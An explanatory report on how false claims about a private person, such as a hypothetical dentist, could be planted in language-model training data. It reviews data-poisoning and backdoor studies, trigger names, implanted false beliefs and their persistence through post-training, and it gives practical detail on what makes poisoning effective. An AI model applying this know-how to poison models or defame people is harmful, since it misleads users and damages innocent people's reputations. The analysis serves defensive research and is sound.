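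When 10 per cent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. The rate was 27 to 33 per cent when half the text was false, and 55 to about 64 per cent when 90 or 100 per cent was. Typically, another 25 to 35 per cent of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 50 to 100 per cent of the text flips more than 55 per cent of answers, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90 per cent and above.

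If the false texts were spread evenly across the facts, these models were trained on several hundred per fact even at the 50 per cent level. That is more than the 250 that were enough to poison a 13-billion-parameter model, yet most answers did not become false. The rate of false answers rose roughly in line with the false share of the text, which is consistent with the calculation above.

Under full poisoning, the models began to change their answers after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, although its settings of 1,024 tokens a step imply about a million. Either amount is small compared with a model's original pretraining set. But no company would update a model on only 52 facts, so this speed is weak evidence of how quickly answers would change in an ordinary update.

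Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, provide a closer test of how true and false statements compete. They continued training eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on text that named the wrong capital for 11 countries. In the setup they describe for two small Qwen2.5 models, they kept 465 true statements about each country's capital and added 500 or 1,000 false ones.

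Five hundred false statements made up 52 per cent of those about each capital. At that level, both small models gave the false capital a higher probability in 18 of 33 cases, which is close to chance. The smaller model had strongly preferred the true capitals before, but now it was nearly indifferent, whichever capital it chose. With 1,000 false statements, or 68 per cent, both models preferred the false capital every time, and all eight models did so in at least 95.8 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the balance of statements in the current training text matters, though the false text was about a third of everything the two small models trained on, and they went through it three times.

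A model's preference for a false answer doesn't always affect its output in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game in which a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cities, based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Poisoning with 1,000 statements made the rule pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. A chatbot that favours "yes" when asked whether a court convicted Ellvig might still recommend her when a patient asks for a nearby dentist.

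One experiment in the same paper is unusually close to her situation, because the falsehood was an accusation of crime and the models answered in their own words. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu added 100 short passages based on the posts to the text used for a small model's further training. The passages made up 1.76 per cent of that text.

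Across three runs, 15 of the poisoned models' 36 answers reported arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text and 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts. Ten of the 12 questions did not mention arson. In another run with only 25 passages, 6 of 12 answers contained the claim, but a single run can't establish that 25 are enough.

Only 7 of the 15 false answers repeated the figure of 183, while others gave 13 or 133. If Ellvig's enemy had written that a court convicted her in 2019, the model might similarly learn the conviction but give another year. This complicates the test for telling a planted claim from a hallucination, because a conviction whose details vary between answers could still come from poisoned data.

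Medical misinformation has had an effect at a much lower rate. In a study that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system. Tian and Rizoiu report that the study used blinded clinical review to judge the harm in passages the models wrote.

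In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.001 per cent would be 2.6 million tokens. That is about 1,550 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, or about six times their 250. The web has plenty of accurate medical text, so the result is a reason not to assume that correct information always outweighs false information. But a higher risk of harmful passages is a looser measure than repetition of one chosen falsehood, and it doesn't show how many documents each falsehood needs. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes the whole training set as likely to propagate errors, which is a broader claim than the finding supports.

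### Using a name as the trigger

Some experiments have tied a model's behaviour to a name in ordinary use. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made models treat text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive. They fine-tuned models of up to 11 billion parameters on roughly 5,000 examples from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, including 20 to 400 poisoned examples. They tested the models on negative texts from 13 other datasets, with Bond's name inserted.

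A 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8 per cent of the test texts when its training data included 100 poisoned examples that labelled negative sentences as positive. Correctly labelled examples also worked, though less well, and a person checking their labels would have found nothing wrong. With 100 carefully selected positive sentences about Bond, the model misclassified 55.6 per cent of the texts, and with 400 it misclassified 77.6 per cent.

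The pretraining data surely mentioned Bond many times, and his fame did not prevent the attack. But the poison linked his name to a favourable tone and didn't contradict any particular fact about him. The models were also trained on the data ten times. After two passes, the 100 wrongly labelled examples caused only 21.4 per cent misclassification. Counting only distinct examples can therefore make an attack look more efficient than it is. In the ratings experiments, Hilel and colleagues also found a significant effect from 100 examples, again when the models chose between given answers.

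Recent work suggests that clean data can help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests in which a user called Michael asked for a bird species and the model replied with an obsolete nineteenth-century name. Earlier work had found that training on such answers can make a model write like someone from that century on other subjects. This model did so in only 8.1 per cent of its later answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice received current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent for Michael but stayed low for other names.

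This is probably because, when every request comes from Michael, the model can attribute the old-fashioned answers to the question about birds rather than to his name. When other people ask the same question and receive modern answers, only the name explains the difference. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. A similar test on Gemma 3 4B reached 77.3 per cent with 600 poisoned examples, but only 7.7 per cent with 100 in a dataset of the same size.

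This is an exception, at least in fine-tuning, to Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data made little difference. It is less clear that contrast would help Ellvig's enemy. A sentence saying that a court convicted Mara Ellvig already names the person convicted, so the model has less to learn from comparing her with other dentists.

*PoisonForge* (2026) examined names as the output of an attack. Ten poisoned examples were enough to teach models to insert years or places in general, but not people's names. Specific targets were easier to make a model write if they had appeared more often in pretraining. An unusual name like Ellvig's might be hard to make a model write unprompted, but a patient who asks about her supplies the name, so the model only has to add a common word such as "fraud".

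### The experiments side by side

The counts below are not interchangeable, because the studies measured different things and some of them trained on the same examples several times.

| Study | Stage | Target | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 0.0035% at 600 million parameters; 0.00016% at 13 billion | Rise in perplexity | Over 200 at every size; 100 documents failed |
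| Souly and colleagues | Continued pretraining | German after a trigger | Varied | 0.1–5% | Share of outputs that switch | Depended on count, hardly on rate |
| Souly and colleagues | SFT of GPT-3.5 Turbo | German after a trigger | 50–90 | Under 0.1% to 9% | Share of answers that switch | Over 80% |
| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 52 known facts | Several hundred per fact | 50%, or 90–100% | False answers | 27–33% at the lower rate; about 55–64% at the higher ones |
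| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining | 11 known capitals | 1,000 per capital | About 35% in two models | Choice between true and false capital | At least 95.8% false |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining | False report of arson arrests | 100 | 1.76% | Open-ended answers | 15 of 36, against 1 of 36 after neutral training |
| Alber and colleagues, as reported by NYU Langone | Training data | Medical misinformation | – | 0.001% | Harm in written passages | Significantly higher risk |
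| Wan and colleagues | SFT | Positive view of "James Bond" | 100 | About 2% | Negative texts labelled positive | 92.8% with wrong labels; 55.6% with correct ones |
| Clarke and colleagues | SFT | Old-fashioned persona for "Michael" | 600 | About 3% | Open-ended answers | 71.9%, against 8.1% without clean data |

### Obscure names and famous ones

Together, the experiments suggest that an obscure name behaves more like a trigger string and a famous name more like a known fact. This is an inference, because none of the studies in the table planted a false claim about an individual person during full pretraining.

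If a training set included 40 accurate pages about Ellvig and 250 that falsely reported a conviction, the false pages would make up 86 per cent of the pages about her. Her enemy's main difficulty would be getting enough pages into the training set for the model to learn the claim at all. For a celebrity with 100,000 accurate pages, the same 250 false pages would make up a quarter of one per cent.

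The comparison somewhat overstates how well the celebrity is protected. Thousands of documents state that Paris is the capital of France, but few state that a particular actor has not been convicted of fraud. Most pages about the actor discuss films and don't contradict the accusation. Pages about Ellvig's opening hours don't contradict an accusation against her either, though they do train the model to continue her name with something other than a crime.

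Her name also differs from a trigger in ways that could make the attack harder. In the Llama experiments, strings that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. That precision helps hide a backdoor, but a claim tied to one exact form of a name would be less useful to an attacker, since patients might type "Dr Ellvig" or misspell it. The model may also have learned associations with other people called Mara or with other dentists that a nonsense string would not have.

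A fact may not be secure just because it is well known, even though models usually recall facts about famous people better. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) likewise reports that, in four models, facts about popular subjects were more likely to turn from correct to incorrect after an update to a related fact. That study measured side effects of updates, so the wrong answers were not necessarily ones that anyone had planted.

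The timing of the competing text may explain part of the conflict. Churina and colleagues, like Tian and Rizoiu, changed models that had already finished pretraining. The many true statements in the original data could no longer offset the new text, which overrode what the models had learned earlier. If so, fame protects a person best when accurate pages are in the same training run as the false ones. A company that updates its model on a small collection of recent pages could weaken that protection for both well-known and little-known people.

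## How a model learns facts about a named person

Suppose that 250 false pages about Mara Ellvig reach a training set. A model could learn to finish the accusation when someone types its opening words, which takes *verbatim memorization*, the ability to reproduce a training text. The same model might never mention a conviction when a patient asks whether she is a good dentist. Mentioning it there would take *factual recall*, the ability to answer a question whose wording never appeared in training.

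A planted claim needs factual recall, because patients don't know the attacker's sentences and so can't prompt the model with them. DFRLab's Llama test, in which the model continued a Russian article almost word for word, showed only memorization. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) counts a model as having learned a personal fact when someone can recover from it a link between a person, a property and a value. In the claim about Ellvig, the property is her criminal record and the value is a fraud conviction.

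### What each further document adds

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked this learning step by step. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In one run, each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Another run used ten different wordings of each passage, and another showed each passage only once.

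The team then gave the model sentences with the ending removed and measured the probability of the right ending. Some sentences were copied from the passages, some were reworded, and some required the model to combine two facts. After every exposure, the probability jumped and then partly declined. The jump was largest for copied sentences, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for combinations. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one.

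The decline followed a simple rule. If *R* is the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after its peak, then:

*R*(*t*₁) − *R*(*t*₂) ≈ *a* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

The constant *a* measures how fast the model forgets. The model loses as much of its gain between 100 and 200 steps as it does between 1,000 and 2,000. Chang and colleagues infer a maximum useful spacing between appearances of a fact, which they call the *learnability threshold*. If the appearances are further apart than that, the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. The threshold is a plausible hypothesis, since they inferred it by extending the fitted lines and did not observe it.

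Ellvig's enemy can't control the spacing. Developers usually shuffle their documents, so pages posted in a single week end up scattered through the whole training run. In a run of a million steps, one of the 250 pages would appear about every 4,000 steps, 40 times the spacing in the experiment.

The number of documents matters for the same reason. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when more of these documents existed, and the team found evidence that the relationship was causal. For a question about Ellvig's criminal record, only pages that mention both her and a conviction would count, and her enemy would have written all of them.

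A model can do well on average and still be unreliable about people who are rarely mentioned. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, that standard evaluations hide these errors.

### Why varied wording helps

Allen-Zhu and Li provided the classic evidence on wording in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a series of papers. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. They trained a model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people and then asked it about the rest. With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly, even though the training text contained the answers. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, it answered over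 96.6 per cent correctly.

Mixing questions and answers about some of the people into the original training also raised accuracy for the others above 85 per cent, even with a single biography each. This result is relevant to commercial models because a commercial model has been trained on enormous numbers of questions and answers before anyone asks it about Ellvig.

A model can learn a fact from one form of text and still fail to give it when prompted in another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, while the other also saw it in other forms, such as questions and dialogues. Both then learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone. Given the start of one of these statements, both completed it correctly more than 99 per cent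 of the time. Given a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), the copy that had seen only statements was never right, while the other was right 97.7 per cent of the time.

The earlier practice helped even when it covered a different kind of fact. The model scored 90 per cent on the list entries after practice on currencies, and still scored 64 per cent after practice on *wrong* capitals. A chatbot's ordinary training in answering questions would therefore probably carry over to a false statement about Ellvig, without any planted questions. But the transfer was incomplete, since even the better-prepared model scored only 16.5 per cent on prompts such as "X's capital is".

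Varied text also helps a model apply a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications. Repetition led to much worse results on questions that required the model to use the fact. For Ellvig, such a question might be whether to trust her with an insurance claim.

Copying the same accusation everywhere is therefore a weak way to plant it, and deduplication may remove most of the copies. Chang and colleagues' results make the case against exact copies less clear. Identical passages produced larger initial gains than reworded ones, but those gains faded faster, and by the end of the run the two were similar. The difference in fading was small, and for reworded test sentences it disappeared in the model closest to the end of pretraining.

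### Biographies inserted a known number of times

The best-controlled evidence about people comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The team trained pairs of open models that differed only in some inserted texts, including chats between users and biographies with made-up details. The main models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The team inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256, so they could measure the effect of repetition.

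After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset could fill in a missing detail nearly every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did far worse when given only the person's name. A patient's question about Ellvig is closer to the name-only test, so results from prompts with supporting details overstate what her enemy could achieve. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could also recall the details. At high repetition counts, the larger of these models did better on the name-only test than the model trained on exact copies.

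Models retained some details of a biography better than others, and occupations, email addresses and identification codes each differed from the rest. A model might therefore learn that a court convicted Ellvig but not the year or the sentence, much as the models in the bushfire experiment repeated the arson claim with the wrong numbers.

Training on five times as much text weakened memorization in nearly every test, even though the number of copies stayed the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. This conflicts with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

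The results may conflict because the models were learning different kinds of things. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor had no competing text and no exact answer to learn. A biography shares its universities, birthplaces and sentence patterns with millions of other documents, and the Hubble tests often required one exact answer. An accusation against Ellvig combines an unusual name with a very common crime, so it isn't obvious which result applies.

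If only a text's share of the training data mattered, the number of copies needed would grow in proportion to the dataset. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the size of the larger Hubble dataset, so 256 copies in Hubble would correspond to about 7,700 in Llama 3. This probably overstates the number needed, because larger models memorized from fewer copies. However, experimenters who deliberately implant false facts by fine-tuning do use numbers in this range. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents in *Believe It or Not* (2025).

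Memorization also depended on when a text appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. It memorized texts inserted only in the last quarter better than texts spread across the whole run. An old rumour about Ellvig is at no disadvantage here, because the developer's ordering of the data determines when the model sees it, whatever the date of the page.

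### Ellvig and a head of state

The table compares Ellvig with the president of an invented country. All the page counts are made up, but they show why the total number of pages about a person can mislead.

| | Mara Ellvig | The president |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pages that name the person | 40 | 2,000,000 |
| Accurate pages about the person's legal record | 0 | 5,000 |
| Planted pages alleging a conviction | 250 | 250 |
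| Planted share of all pages naming the person | 86% | 0.01% |
| Planted share of pages about the legal record | 100% | 5% |

The president is still safer, but by a factor of about 20 rather than several thousand, because few pages about a president concern convictions.

Truth may have a small advantage when true and false claims appear equally often in the training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, but it also identifies a flaw in the usual test. If half the documents give the right answer and the other half are split evenly among ten errors, a model that merely copies those frequencies gives the right answer 50 per cent of the time and each error 5 per cent. The right answer then beats any single error even though the model has no preference for truth. A planted claim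 isn't split this way if the pages all allege the same conviction.

### When the model knows nothing

Without the planted pages, a model could draw on thousands of accounts to answer a question about the president, but for Ellvig it would have to guess or respond that it has no information. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as festivals, elections and medical terms, and found that how often they guess depends heavily on the model and the question.

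Jung and Gonen asked six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, about nonexistent things. The models answered as if the thing were real in 16.2 per cent of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 per cent when asked what the name meant. Overall rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen also tested newer commercial models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, and report that even frontier models failed to decline, especially when the question presupposed that the thing existed. The question "What sentence did Mara Ellvig receive?" similarly presupposes a conviction.

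The benchmark left out people, and a company may train its chatbot to be more careful about people than about other subjects. The models that declined to answer most often also tended to decline more on real subjects, so caution can make a model deny knowing someone who appears in its training data. Direct evidence about named individuals is mostly anecdotal. A doctoral student reports in *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life From a Week of First-Person Video?* (2025) that GPT-4o wrongly said he was allergic to cats, while the smaller GPT-4o mini said it had no information about his allergies.

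Planted pages might also lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline. If it declines because it doesn't recognise a name, a few hundred false pages could make the name familiar enough. This is a guess, but researchers could test it with pages about an invented person.

### What models associate with ordinary people

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) is the largest audit of this kind. It first tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most gave much more consistent answers about the famous people. Ministral 8B showed almost no confidence about the invented names, which Staufer and Morehouse attribute to a built-in safeguard.

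In the next step of the study, 303 residents of the European Union checked what GPT-4o, now an old model, associated with their own names. Each participant chose which details to look up.

| Detail | Participants who chose it | Correct answers | Online, according to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
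| Employer | 7 | 14% | 57% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Convictions | 3 | 33% | 33% |

GPT-4o did well on details it could guess from a person's name or from what is true of most people, but badly on most details it would have had to learn. Most participants who looked up their occupation thought it was online, yet the model got it right only twice. It would probably have guessed from her name that Mara Ellvig was a woman, even if it didn't know she was a dentist. Seven of the eight participants who checked how many people they had killed got a correct answer, most likely because models tend to default to zero.

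The model did seem to learn some details. It was right about 60 per cent of those that participants had seen or put online, compared with 33 per cent of the others. But details that are online may also be easier to guess.

The method limits what the audit can show about a patient's question. Each prompt was a sentence cut off two characters into its last word, with an instruction to output only the completed word. This gave GPT-4o little chance to decline, and some fragments included the first two characters of the true answer. Only three people looked up convictions, far too few to estimate how often a model wrongly calls somebody a criminal. Still, the results for occupation and date of birth suggest that a model often learns little from a few ordinary pages about a person, and an enemy who published a few false pages about her would face the same difficulty.

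### Two people with one name

A model learns from text that mentions a name, which several people may share. In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme (2026) list merged identities among the known causes of false statements about people and find that technical research has paid little attention to such errors.

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) shows that models can need more than a name to tell two people apart. It includes five pairs of historical people from the Mongol world whose names look identical. Given only the names, five models failed to tell any of the pairs apart. When the models also had evidence from sources, such as dates and family ties, the only failure was one case where a model declined to decide.

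A user can supply some of this evidence in a question. For this reason, *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for extracting a model's knowledge, gives the model a short description with each name. Asking about "Mara Ellvig, the dentist" may help a model distinguish her from a singer with the same name, but only if the training text contained enough information to tell them apart. Staufer notes that models tend to group rarely mentioned people together, which makes their individual details hard to recover.

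Namesakes can help or hinder an attacker. If a well-known singer were also called Mara Ellvig, thousands of pages about concerts would compete with the accusation. But a model that learned the claim anyway might also attach it to the singer, harming someone the attacker had never heard of.

A model can also confuse people with the subjects they write about. In August 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. His byline appeared beside accounts of the offences, though he didn't share a name with the defendants. Copilot can search the web, so the mistake may have come from articles it retrieved rather than from its training. Either way, nobody had planted a falsehood. Accurate pages can lead to a false accusation if they repeatedly put an innocent person's name next to a crime.

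### From the claim back to the name

A model that can recall a fact when given a person's name often can't recall the name when given the fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*, where they found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Their tests used invented celebrities, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington. Some training sentences gave the name first and others the description.

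The training penalty explains much of this. The sentence "Mara Ellvig was convicted of fraud" trains the model to predict "fraud" after her name, but not her name after "fraud". A patient who asks about Ellvig supplies her name, so the model can repeat the claim, as her enemy wants. Someone who asks which local dentists have criminal convictions might not see her name, so searching a model for accusations rather than for people could miss her.

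Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the effect persists even with trillions of training tokens, and that they reduced it by also training on reversed text while keeping names intact. Real news reports may weaken it too, since they often put the crime before the name in one sentence and after it in the next. The effect applies to what a model learned in training, so a chatbot that finds a page about Ellvig through web search can usually link the name and the claim in either direction.

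A model doesn't always recall facts best when given the person's name. In the Hubble chats, each user had a username and a persona that the messages only hinted at. When given a username, the models picked the right persona from ten options about as often as chance, but the best model picked the right username 34 per cent of the time when given a persona, after training on 64 copies. If an attacker only hinted at Ellvig's guilt, a model asked about her might therefore be less likely to call her guilty than if the attacker had stated it.

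### Denials that repeat the claim

A correction usually has to mention the falsehood it corrects, so it could reinforce that falsehood if a model learns mainly from the repeated claim. Slocum and colleagues noticed in 2025 that disclaimers at the top of false documents did little to stop models from learning the claims as true. Another team confirmed the effect in 2026 and called it *negation neglect*.

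Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reused existing documents about a fictional dentist in Portland to fine-tune Qwen3-8B. The training data contained about 10,000 documents on the dentist and as many ordinary ones. In one version, text before and after each document about the dentist stated firmly that its contents were untrue. None of the finished model's answers treated the claims as false. Without warnings, 30 per cent did, but this figure varied so much between runs that the warnings may have made no difference. For a false story that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic sprint, the figure was 22 per cent with or without warnings.

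Under the strict scoring, a model that invented opening hours for the dentist's practice counted as having accepted the story, even if it didn't repeat a specific claim. The planted documents also made up half the training text, far more than any rumour would in pretraining. Even so, the result gives developers serious reason to doubt that labelling false pages will make them harmless.

The same kind of model handles such a warning correctly when the document is in its prompt. Penman suggests that fine-tuning may differ because the warning takes up few tokens compared with the story. Each token adds to the training penalty, so a model can reduce most of the penalty by learning to predict the story. Penman's remedy, which changes the training updates instead of the text, raised the share of answers treating the dentist as fictional to 76 per cent. It works only if the developer already knows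 which documents are false, and Penman has tested it only with small add-ons to one 8-billion-parameter model.

A good correction states what actually happened, rather than attaching a warning to the false story. In Tian and Rizoiu's small bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts rarely repeated the arson claim, which suggests that such a correction can teach a model the truth even when it concerns the same rumour.

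Journalists would write many such corrections for the president, but Ellvig might post only one denial on her practice's website. If that denial said only that she had not been convicted of fraud, it could become the first page on her own site to connect her name with the crime. A statement that she has held a clean licence since she qualified would give the model something true to learn and also help a chatbot that finds the page by searching.

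## Whether a planted claim survives later training

Before patients can ask a chatbot about Mara Ellvig, the company puts the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. It may later train the model on newer text, and it will eventually replace the model. A false claim about her learned in pretraining has to survive these stages to keep reaching patients. It often can, because most later training has nothing to do with her.

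### Fine-tuning and preference tuning

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining data could still change a model's beliefs after post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using public datasets of helpful and safe conversations.

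Three of the four attacks used a trigger. The fourth, *belief manipulation*, had none and was meant to affect every user. It covered 50 product comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the attacker's answer was always wrong, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The poisoned data consisted of chats in which a user asked for the comparison and the assistant gave the attacker's answer.

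After both stages of post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas was slightly smaller and made up an area for each state.

The attack used 100 million tokens of poisoned text, or about a million per comparison if the team divided it evenly. At 50 tokens a chat, that would be 20,000 chats for each false belief. The main measure was again a forced choice between two answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test false beliefs at lower poisoning rates. They also report an attack that lasted at a rate of only 0.001 per cent, but it made models write gibberish after a trigger.

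Graf and colleagues later used some of the same brand pairs in their study of web comments and found that fine-tuning removed most of the effect, even at 0.1 per cent. Poison therefore sometimes survives post-training.

The only attack that left no measurable effect was meant to make models obey harmful requests. Safety training directly contradicts that behaviour with many examples of safe replies to harmful requests, whereas ordinary conversations rarely involve comparing printers. This probably explains part of the difference, though Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. Ellvig's case is more like the printer comparison, because hardly any fine-tuning examples would mention her. A company could train its chatbot not to accuse private individuals of crimes, but this might only hide the claim until someone words a question differently.

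Later work suggests that facts survive post-training better than behaviour does. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B on documents that presented invented things as real, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. The finished model assigned a probability of about 95 per cent to these things being real, compared with 53 per cent for a model not trained on the documents.

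The same documents were meant to make the model care about animal welfare. The model scored 46 out of 100 on this behaviour after post-training, compared with 29 without the documents and 66 when the team trained a finished chatbot on them. Learning that something exists is simpler than learning that a dentist has a conviction, and 200,000 examples are a fraction of what a commercial model receives. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect ordinary post-training to remove a well-learned claim.

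### How firmly a model can hold a false fact

A patient who doubts the answer about Ellvig might ask the chatbot whether it is sure. *Believe It or Not*, the study of implanted facts mentioned earlier, tested how well false facts survive this kind of questioning. Slocum and colleagues planted 24 of them, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chatbot.

For each fact, the team started with a several-paragraph description of a world where it was true. A language model planned different types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised them. They trained the chatbot on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

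One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the chatbot applied the claim in related tasks, the team asked it for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the chatbot, they said it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue with it for four turns.

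Most of the facts held up, and the chatbot sometimes tried to win the other model over. In a separate test, giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference. How well a fact held depended mostly on how plausible it was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Well |
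| Event the training data covered | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour | Well |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly well |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge |

The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

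Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. A strict version of this test, run on a smaller model, detected most of the planted falsehoods. It missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, so the most plausible falsehoods looked the same as real knowledge.

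The claim that a dentist was convicted of fraud is plausible, and the model may know nothing that contradicts it. If a chatbot had learned the claim as thoroughly as these facts, asking "Are you sure?" would be a poor way to expose it. But 40,000 documents on a single falsehood contain about 20 million tokens, far more than one person with a grudge could get into a training set. The challenges also took place in conversation, so they don't show what further training would do.

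### Consistency and credibility

The same study examined which features of the documents made a false fact stick. The team started with documents that contradicted the intended story, supported it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Revising them to agree with the story and state the claim clearly made a large difference, much larger than making them more realistic.

The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered either. When the team rewrote the documents to credit well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, the results were about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered some scores, but it also made the documents more generic.

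The training penalty may explain this. Every document that gives 450°F raises the probability of that answer, while documents that give different temperatures raise the probabilities of competing answers. A famous institute's name in the paragraph doesn't change the temperature the model is learning to predict. Pages that all accuse Ellvig of the same crime could therefore teach the model the claim effectively even if they came from anonymous blogs.

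However, the experiment didn't test the case that would matter most to her, in which a newspaper and a blog contradict each other. All the documents supported the same falsehood, so the result doesn't show that a newspaper's correction would influence a model no more than an anonymous accusation. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did learn to favour sources that looked reliable.

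Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the model answered direct questions, but much less well when it had to use the fact in its reasoning.

### Repeating a claim and acting on it

A model can repeat a claim without acting on it. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on 1,000 false statements about each capital. In direct tests, the models almost always preferred the false answer, but in a guessing game they chose it at most 14.4 percentage points more often than clean models did.

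Each of the game's seven questions asks whether a country's capital is among four of the eight cities. The true and false capitals have different answers to four of the questions, so at least three of those four answers usually have to match the false capital for it to win.

This means part of the gap comes from the rules, which allow an occasional wrong answer. But the smallest model favoured the false capital on only 42 per cent of single questions that separated the two cities, compared with 27 to 29 per cent in clean models. It had favoured the false capital in every direct test, so the effect was much weaker even on a single indirect question.

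The opposite mismatch also occurs. When Tian and Rizoiu used 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The true answer's lead in those cases had almost disappeared. A company that only asked its model whether Ellvig had a conviction, and got the right answer, could miss a similar shift.

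A model may be more likely to act on a planted claim if it writes the claim down first. One poisoned model correctly answered the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital. When told to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the euro. Across 231 questions to three poisoned models, the answer fitted the false capital 63 times when the model named the capital first, and once when it gave only the answer. Few of these questions met the paper's strict conditions for a fair comparison, so the counts are only suggestive. Still, a chatbot that first summarised each local dentist's background might write out Ellvig's supposed conviction and then advise against her, even if it would have recommended her when asked only for a name.

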